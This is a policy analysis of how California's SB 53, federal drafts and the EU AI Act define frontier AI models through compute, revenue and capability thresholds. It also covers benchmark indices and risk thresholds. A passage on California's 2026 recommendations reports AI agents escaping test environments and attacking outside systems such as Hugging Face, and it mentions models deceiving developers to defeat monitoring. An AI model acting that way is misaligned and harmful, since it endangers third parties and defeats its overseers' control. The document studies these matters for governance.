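All three states fixed the number in statute, which makes it slow to change. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this with leaving the number to an agency. Agencies usually have more technical expertise and can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law. A statute has more democratic legitimacy, and opponents have fewer grounds for challenging it in court. Legislators can combine the two by writing a general definition and letting an agency fill in and update the details.

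That arrangement has become riskier for a federal agency. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Under the major questions doctrine, judges also look for clear authorisation from Congress before they uphold an agency rule of great economic or political importance. An agency that relied on vague wording to change a compute threshold could therefore lose in court, so Congress would have to grant that power explicitly.

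An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition. According to the California Assembly (2025), legislators removed that power while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns, and gave the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. The Governor of California (2025) says the department will recommend updates every year based on technical developments, international standards and the views of interested parties. The department can recommend a lower threshold, but the legislature has to pass it.

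So far the fixed number has not had very heavy consequences, because the three laws mainly require disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three, supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This approach fits Heim and Koessler's view that a crude measure should trigger only light and reversible duties.

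### What the revenue test adds

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about a new frontier model when it releases one, report critical safety incidents to the state and refrain from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, and regularly send the state its assessments of risk from models it uses internally.

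A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is under its control or shares an owner with it. The law counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. A small laboratory that belongs to a big retailer would therefore count as a large developer if it had trained a frontier model. Thomson Reuters earns billions of dollars a year, but its Thomson model used too little compute for the law to apply.

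The revenue test is mainly meant to protect smaller companies, as the legislature states in its findings. Unlike the price of 10^26 operations, the revenue figure does not fall over time. The California Assembly reports that legislators widened the exemption during the debate by raising the figure from $100 million to $500 million.

Revenue is an awkward measure of a young AI company's size, however. A start-up that raised $3 billion from investors and trained one of the world's most capable models would have only the basic duties if it had nothing to sell. Even after a successful launch, it would not count as large until the following January, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape for years how California manages risk.

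### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to go further and base the law's coverage on the company instead of the model. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and has since moved to OpenAI.

They expect the definition of training compute to get harder to apply as development changes. Developers restart failed runs from a saved checkpoint, for example, and a law would have to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If models learn continuously while people use them, training compute might come to include everything a model does. If a covered model discovers a better architecture and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, the law would also have to specify whether the new model is covered. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

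They also point to risks that don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that would let a foreign government build powerful systems, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might combine hundreds of small models, each below the compute threshold, into a system more dangerous than one large model. Two models could also be dangerous together if one is a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weaker model that has the knowledge but can't act on it. A rule that evaluates each model separately would miss this risk.

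Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative resembles the way American law treats banks and insurers. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole institution because its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail. A drug, once manufactured, doesn't become more dangerous when the company's management changes, so regulators approve it as a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking because its products change quickly and their safety depends on how the company monitors, secures and updates them.

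Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the number only as an illustration, and suggest that a legislature could count spending on compute alone or combine several tests. They argue that such a threshold should need revising less often, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models. Legislators without technical training can also follow company spending more easily than changes in training methods.

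They think it would be no better to regulate uses instead of models or companies. HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI systems involved in important decisions about people. They argue that a small business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. People who only use a model can also do little about a tendency to deceive that it acquired in training.

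SB 53 only partly matches their proposal. It imposes duties on companies, but none apply until a company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most then concern only its frontier models. Anthropic has stated that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26. If such a model is below the threshold by California's counting rules, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, however capable it is. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold. A $1 billion spending test would cover Anthropic whatever the size of its latest training run.

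A spending test would still need careful drafting. The sample definition of covered research depends on whether a project aims to match or surpass typical human reasoning, which a company could dispute. A company could also divide its spending among related firms, so the law would need something like California's rule on affiliates. But accountants and courts have long experience with disputes over spending and corporate control, and very little with disputes over what counts as training compute.

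### Small developers

The main objection to any size test is that a small developer can also build a dangerous model. *Senate Bill No. 53* acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

In 2025, DeepSeek showed that a strong model could be trained for relatively little money. It estimated that renting the hardware for its V3 model's final training run cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The run processed 14.8 trillion tokens and used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of California's threshold. Yet V3 became the base for R1, DeepSeek's leading reasoning model.

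Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the newest risks should appear first at the few companies that can spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They count between five and ten of these in the United States. The government would learn what to expect before the same capabilities spread by supervising those companies closely, and it would not waste its few experts on hundreds of smaller firms.

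The strength of that answer depends on how much time the warning gives. If algorithms improve 3x a year and the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year. A model that costs $126 million to train today would cost about $30 million after one year and $7 million after two. If a legislature needed a year to recognise a danger and another to pass a law, it would be acting just as small companies could afford to reproduce that danger. Distillation could shorten the period further. A size test is therefore a reasonable way to set priorities, but it cannot keep a dangerous capability under supervision for long.

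*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, such as its number of employees, from those based on training cost, the model's properties or its impact, such as how many people use it. The report expresses caution about general measures of company size. It considers compute the most attractive cost measure, but best used with other metrics. It also advises policymakers to keep the ability to replace a metric as well as change its value. SB 53 combines compute with company size, but gives no agency the power to replace either.

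These state laws leave out one option, a test based on impact. Counting users could cover a widely used model that took little compute to train, but only after release, when any harm may already have begun. It would also miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

### Federal drafts and Anthropic's proposal

Federal legislators began with a definition that matches California's, Maldonado reports. It appears in a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in early June 2026. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week, on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week.

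A single federal definition would spare developers from following several state ones. The states' current agreement may not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope can look minor but have often held up legislation. Maldonado objects that a federal law with California's wording would only spread a threshold that lacks a technical basis. She wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and revise it regularly.

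Anthropic's framework and draft bill keep a compute threshold but, according to McCandlish, lower it to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure. To be covered, a developer would also need at least $500 million in revenue from AI or $1 billion in research spending. At the prices used above, a training run of that size costs about $13 million, which many companies can afford. The financial tests would therefore do more than the compute threshold to exclude small developers.

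Those tests would cover a different set of developers from California's. A large retailer that trained a frontier model for its own use would be a large developer in California because of its ordinary sales. Under Anthropic's proposal it might not count, since it has no AI revenue, unless it spent enough on research. But the research test would cover the start-up with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell, which closes the most obvious gap in the Californian law. The test's threshold is $1 billion, the same figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan used in their example.

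Critics charge that the proposal favors incumbents, since a leading company would be writing rules for its competitors. The financial tests weaken that charge because they would exempt small companies. Anthropic would itself be covered, and the lower compute threshold would bring in Claude models that now fall below California's. The charge is stronger for well-funded challengers. A company that spends $1 billion on research before it has any income would have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic, which already has the staff and procedures to do so. If the law only required a published safety framework, the expense would be minor for such a company, but a licence requirement or a long wait for approval could delay its first product by months.

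### California's 2026 recommendations

California may soon impose much heavier duties on developers covered by its definition. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that one proposal was to treat loss-of-control events, such as the attack on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as critical safety incidents.

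SB 53 defines such incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, whose threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage would usually not qualify.

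The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* says developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would shrink from 15 days to 48 hours. Independent evaluators licensed by the state would examine companies continuously. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model immediately. The company could challenge the order in court, but the order would remain in force in the meantime, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

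These proposals would make the choice of threshold matter far more than it did for a disclosure law. Yet none of the main recommendations listed in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would change it from 10^26 operations. The governor's announcement promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", while Wiblin describes standards for large frontier companies. If the state kept its present definition of a frontier model, the stricter reporting rules might not cover an escape by a highly capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

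The report also introduces a different use of compute in law. Companies would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that AI systems use to carry out AI research. If the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, became unacceptable, the state could cap that share. These rules would regulate how a company uses its chips, regardless of how much compute any single model took to train. That is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach than anything in SB 53. The law would also have to define AI research, and Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work if the definition is not careful.

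The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature, which reconvenes on 7 December 2026, acts on them. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Legislators could bring it into force immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, or they could pass it by simple majority in a special session, in which case it would take effect about three months after the session. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has welcomed the report, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI-run research among the parts he endorsed.

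## The European Union's rebuttable presumption

The European Union's AI Act also contains a compute threshold, but unlike in California, crossing it doesn't settle a model's status. The Act's most demanding category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The test for this category doesn't use the term "frontier model", but asks whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 of the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is close to the definition of frontier AI that governments adopted at Bletchley and Seoul. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, but its provider (the company that puts it on the market) can try to rebut the presumption.

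The Act treats a model's high capability relative to other models as a sign of risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the Union market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model, so the Commission does not have to prove any such harm. The Commission can also classify a model by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

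### The lower threshold of 10^23

A model can be classified as having systemic risk only if it is general-purpose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, but sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide an indicative test. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The annex explains how to count compute. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

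According to the guidelines, 10^23 FLOP is typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the formula 6 × N × D, that amount is about 17 trillion tokens. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, took about seven times the threshold to train, so the test covers many models that were never near the frontier.

The figure was ten times lower in the Commission's working paper, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it because its examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits and, in its view, were not representative of the models the law should cover.

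Exceptions are possible on both sides of the 10^23 FLOP threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it produces text. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattacks. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they are classified as posing systemic risk.

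### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then, which may be months before the model exists. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, even after release, because the Commission treats all later training by the same provider as training of the same model. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

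The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The most direct argument is that the model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Evidence can include benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts from scaling analyses. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data, training techniques and expected use of tools. An early forecast may be weak evidence, since scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities.

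The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider the model's actual or expected benchmark scores and how far it exceeds the compute threshold. It will not exclude a model because of safeguards, since in its view a model that needs them still poses the risk.

The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the Commission is considering the provider's arguments, and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts those arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the facts change substantially after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

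The rule compares a model with "the most advanced models", so it has a relative threshold behind its fixed one. The Commission states that the required level of capability will change over time, but not how far behind the leading model another must be to fall outside the category. Article 51 calls for suitable technical tools and benchmarks, but the Commission has yet to specify them, so a company preparing a rebuttal doesn't know what score it would need.

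The Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced when the provider notifies the Commission about it. Article 52 has no express procedure for removing a model that entered the category through its training compute once newer models have overtaken it. The provider could argue that the model no longer meets the definition, but would have no set date or form for doing so.

### Designation and Annex XIII

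The Commission can also add a model by decision, known as designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission can designate a model of any size, but it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces.

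| Criterion | What the annex mentions |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Their number |
| Data | Quality or size, for example in tokens |
| Training compute | FLOP, or a combination of estimated cost, time and energy use |
| Modalities | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each |
| Benchmarks and evaluations | Tasks the model can do without more training, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools |
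| Business reach | Presumed to have a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users in the Union |
| End users | Number registered |

The annex does not weight its criteria, and only one has a numerical threshold. Passing 10,000 business users creates a presumption about the model's impact on the market, but does not automatically classify the model as a systemic risk.

It is uncertain whether reach alone could justify designation. Recital 111 of the AI Act says a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but mediocre model would lack. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an early set of questions and answers, took the broader view that models behind the state of the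 art could also pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks). If a provider challenged a designation based only on reach, the Court of Justice would have to decide which reading prevails.

A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can request a reassessment, giving objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed the compute threshold and failed to report it. In that case, the duties apply from the date the model met the condition, and the provider may also have to pay a fine.

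### One model, four outcomes

Suppose a company plans a text model with 60 billion active parameters and 25 trillion training tokens. The architecture formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is general-purpose, but the presumption of high-impact capabilities does not apply.

The company then decides to add reinforcement learning that will take another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. It has two weeks from that decision to notify the Commission. With the notification, it submits a forecast that the model will average 62 on a set of benchmarks where the leading models score between 85 and 90. Its case is fairly good, because the model is far behind the leaders and only 10% above the threshold. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the category.

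A year later, the company trains the same model further and its average rises to 88. The leaders have reached 90 to 93, so the model is much closer to them than before. Because this is a substantial change, the company has to notify the Commission again. The Commission could put the model back in the category or decide that it is still too far behind.

Suppose instead that the company had skipped the reinforcement learning and stayed at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model gains 40,000 registered business users in the Union, many of whom let it operate other software. The scientific panel sends an alert, and the Commission designates the model because of its reach, autonomy and access to tools. If most of those users leave, the company can cite the loss when it asks for a reassessment.

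The hardest case for the rule is a company that uses better methods to match the leaders with the same 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Article 51, its model has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the category regardless of compute. Article 52, read literally, requires the company to report this. But under the guidelines, only a compute threshold can trigger the duty to notify until the Commission adds other tests (a separate threshold covers companies that modify another provider's model). On the Commission's reading, the company would have the other duties of a systemic-risk provider but would not have to report that its model qualifies, so the Commission would have to discover the model itself. This gap will matter more if developers keep reaching the frontier with less compute.

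### The record by late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

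The Commission used these powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

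Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission doesn't seem to have published this list, and no notification, successful rebuttal or designation seems to have become public. Some companies may well have notified the Commission privately, but outsiders can't tell which models are classified as having systemic risk, or whether any company has persuaded the Commission to leave one out.

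The voluntary code of practice offers companies a way to demonstrate compliance, but signing it is only weak evidence that a company's models are in the category. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, but the Act still applies to it.

The threshold has stayed at 10^25. Article 51 allows the Commission, and when necessary requires it, to update the threshold by delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still block such an act. The Commission has said in its published answers that it might change the number or add further thresholds.

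The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, convened experts to advise on how to categorise models, and in 2025 it published six reports on capabilities, categorisation and risk evaluation (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*). It also commissioned an outside study of user numbers as a criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), which does not represent the Commission's position. None of this work has yet led to a new threshold.

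*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal Commission note from early 2026 that appears to make reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but postpone work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

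In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52. No delegated act seems to have changed the compute threshold since.

### Flexibility against certainty

In principle, the European rule can correct both kinds of error that result from a compute threshold. A provider can argue that a large but unremarkable model should not count, and the Commission can add a smaller model that is as capable as the leading ones. California's regulators can make neither correction, because the legislature fixed the definition in the statute. The Commission can also change its threshold without a new law.

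This flexibility leaves developers less certain of their position. A company at 5 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify, but it can't rule out designation, and Annex XIII doesn't specify which combination of scores and users would be enough. The guidelines help only partly, since they don't bind providers and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company just above 10^25 FLOP has the full duties and doesn't know whether the Commission will release it from them. It must be ready to comply either way, so a successful rebuttal saves it the continuing expense but little of the initial work.

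The uncertainty is tolerable for a company whose model the Commission designates, because its duties start only after the decision and it can ask for a reassessment. It is worse for a company whose model matches the leading ones but was trained with less compute than the threshold, because under the text of the Act its duties may already have begun. Published benchmark levels would help such companies more than a new FLOP figure would, and would also give the Commission a consistent basis for judging rebuttals.

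So far, the presumption seems to have created uncertainty for developers, and the public has seen little of its flexibility. The Commission has published no decision, so companies cannot learn from each other's cases what evidence it accepts. The fixed threshold also covers a growing number of models that are well behind the leaders, and each of their providers must either comply or argue for an exception. The longer list makes it harder for regulators to concentrate on the few companies building the most capable models, as Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, told Soares they should.

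Raising the threshold would shorten the list but could exclude models that belong on it. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below California's figure of 10^26. If the Union adopted that figure, the Commission would have to designate the leading ones individually, which it does not appear to have done publicly.

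## Definitions by measured capability and by danger

The European Union's criterion of high-impact capabilities and the Frontier Model Forum's criterion both compare a model's abilities with those of other models, but neither specifies which tests to use. To apply such a definition, a regulator would have to choose the tests, set the conditions for running them, combine the results and decide what score is enough. It would also have to compare models that were never evaluated on the same tests. Developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once scores approach 100%, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common.

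### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this problem by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. It uses a statistical model that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2025, similar to those that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Software searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. When some models have been tested on two benchmarks, their scores link the two, so the software can also compare models tested on only one of them.

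The table applies the formula to two imaginary benchmarks, both with an α of 0.1.

| Model's capability | Score on an easier benchmark (D = 130) | Score on a harder benchmark (D = 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |
| 180 | 99% | 88% |

A model that scored 88% on the easier test has a capability of about 150. One that scored 73% on the harder test is at about 170, so it is the stronger model despite its lower score.

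The prediction depends only on the difference between C and D, so the numbers on the scale are set by convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130. The difference between two scores does show how much the odds of success change, and on a benchmark with an α of 0.1, ten more points of capability multiply those odds by about 2.7.

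### Frontier models as record holders

The ECI puts every model on one scale. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, count a model as frontier if it has a higher ECI score than every model released before it. They also use a company version, in which a model only has to outscore its own developer's earlier models.

The two versions can disagree, as Anthropic's scores for some models of early 2025 show. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 followed two months later with scores of 140.5 and 137. Both were their companies' new flagships, but neither was a frontier model by the industry-wide rule because neither beat o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would qualify under the company rule because it set a record for Anthropic. GPT-4.5 would fail both rules because o1 was also an OpenAI model. However, the company rule would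 also admit the best model of a developer years behind everyone else.

Both rules work better for drawing a trend line, as Anterola and colleagues do, than for deciding who has legal duties. Scores contain error, and a record can depend on a fraction of a point. If a new model were truly one point better than the record holder, and each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the new model would still score lower about a third of the time.

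### The result for Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues apply the company rule to the narrower question of whether AI has sped up AI research enough to call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each define this threshold differently. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating".

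The first two are closer than they look. A year at twice the normal rate produces one extra year of progress. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's version produces the same amount, because three months at five times the normal rate yield fifteen months of progress. The paper therefore proposes a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months. The rate is:

rate = (score of the new model − score of an earlier record holder) / time between their releases

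Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 161 on the company's own variant of the index. The previous record holder, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so the calculation starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 in November 2025. That is a gain of 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate, the paper uses the period from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic's models gained 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well short of the threshold of 5, which would have required a score of about 175.

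Mythos Preview was clearly a frontier model under the company rule, but it did not show the acceleration that the common threshold requires. However, a ratio of 2.66 sustained for a year would meet the doubling requirement, which is the first half of Anthropic's own test.

The calculation can't show what caused the faster progress, which might have come from more computing power. It also measures only past progress, since a new model's gains were made before that model could help with research. And scores from different editions of an index aren't directly comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 138 in this calculation, which took its figures from a PDF and is slightly imprecise, but 140.5 in the figures Kaplan published in November.

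### Where benchmarks fail as a criterion

The ECI formula also shows why benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. In the table above, a rise in capability from 170 to 180 adds 15 points to the score on the harder test but only about one on the easier test. An index stays useful as long as some of its benchmarks are still hard, so its operators have to keep adding new ones, and each addition can change the scores of existing models. Anterola and colleagues considered METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, as an alternative to the ECI, but by May 2026 it was also close to the maximum it could measure.

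When the leading models all score near a benchmark's ceiling, it cannot reliably rank them. In Amin's collection of published scores, which runs to March 2026, the top five coding models were within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. That gap is six or seven of the test's 500 problems. At a score of about 80%, each result has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone, so a record on this benchmark would have depended largely on luck. The top models' reasoning scores were 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and that gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

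Strength in one field is also only a moderate guide to strength in another. Across Amin's 34 models, coding and science scores had a correlation of 0.72, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. A model's coding score predicts its science score with a margin of about 16 points either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points lower in science than predicted, while Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on average. DeepSeek's models went from 11 points above the prediction to 5 below over four releases. Most of the scores come from the developers, and the typical prediction error is 8 points, so the company averages are only suggestive.

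The ECI gives each model a single value of C, so it cannot show such differences. A law that instead covered any model leading in at least one field would cover too many models. If ten equally good models took twenty unrelated tests, each would have an 88% chance of coming first in at least one.

Test results also come too late to govern the start of a training run, although tests on unfinished versions can give some warning. A rule that depends on release dates would miss unreleased models. The internal model that Anthropic reported in November 2026 scored about seven points higher than the best publicly available Claude model in Kaplan's table, and it would have held the record without counting as a frontier model.

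### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Definitions by danger classify a model by the harm it could do, regardless of its rank. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold that a company or regulator might use for this purpose.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used in training | What the model can do | Likelihood and severity of harm |
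| Example | 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act | Ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | A maximum increase in the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage |
| When a value is available | Before training | Once there is a model to test | After testing, and with assumptions about users and defences |
| Connection with risk | Very imperfect proxy | Better proxy, but still imperfect | Direct, but estimates are unreliable |
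| Recommended use | First filter for scrutiny and precautions | Main trigger for extra safety measures | Help to set capability thresholds, and inform decisions without determining them |

Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For each plant, the British nuclear regulator considers an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

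Koessler and colleagues argue for such limits in AI mainly because the limits refer directly to harm to society, and so can help ensure that companies go ahead only when the risk is acceptable to society. Limits for different dangers can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't tolerate far more risk from one than another. And a company that commits to a limit in advance can't decide after seeing the estimate that the risk was acceptable all along. But AI risk estimates are poor, and a limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Someone also has to decide how much harm is worth accepting for the benefits, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to do so.

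They therefore recommend that a company first choose an acceptable level of risk, then model how an AI system could contribute to harm, and finally find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that level. The company then uses that ability as its day-to-day threshold. They found that in 2024 companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm and neglected how likely it was to do so.

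For the modelling step, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm from each type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause $5 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a publicly available model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises by $100 million to $150 million. If the limit on added harm is $80 million, the model is too dangerous. But if the developer offers it only to vetted customers, and this prevents four fifths of the added harm, the remaining $20 million is within the limit. Releasing the weights could raise the added harm above $100 million, because users could then remove the safeguards.

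A risk threshold therefore classifies a model together with how its developer releases it. This makes it useful for deciding how to release a model but poorly suited to defining a kind of model.

### How companies set thresholds by field

The large developers publish safety frameworks with a separate threshold for each danger. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' frameworks, using the versions available by April 2026.

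| Field | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None since February 2026 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits relevant vulnerabilities. Critical: does much more against hardened targets, with little or no human help |
| Biological weapons | CB-1: help with producing known types of weapon. CB-2: a higher tier, for harm far beyond that of COVID-19 | A first level of help comparable to CB-1 | High, comparable to CB-1, and Critical |
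| Automated AI research | Twice the expected rate of progress | Progress "substantially accelerating" | Five times the 2024 rate for several months |

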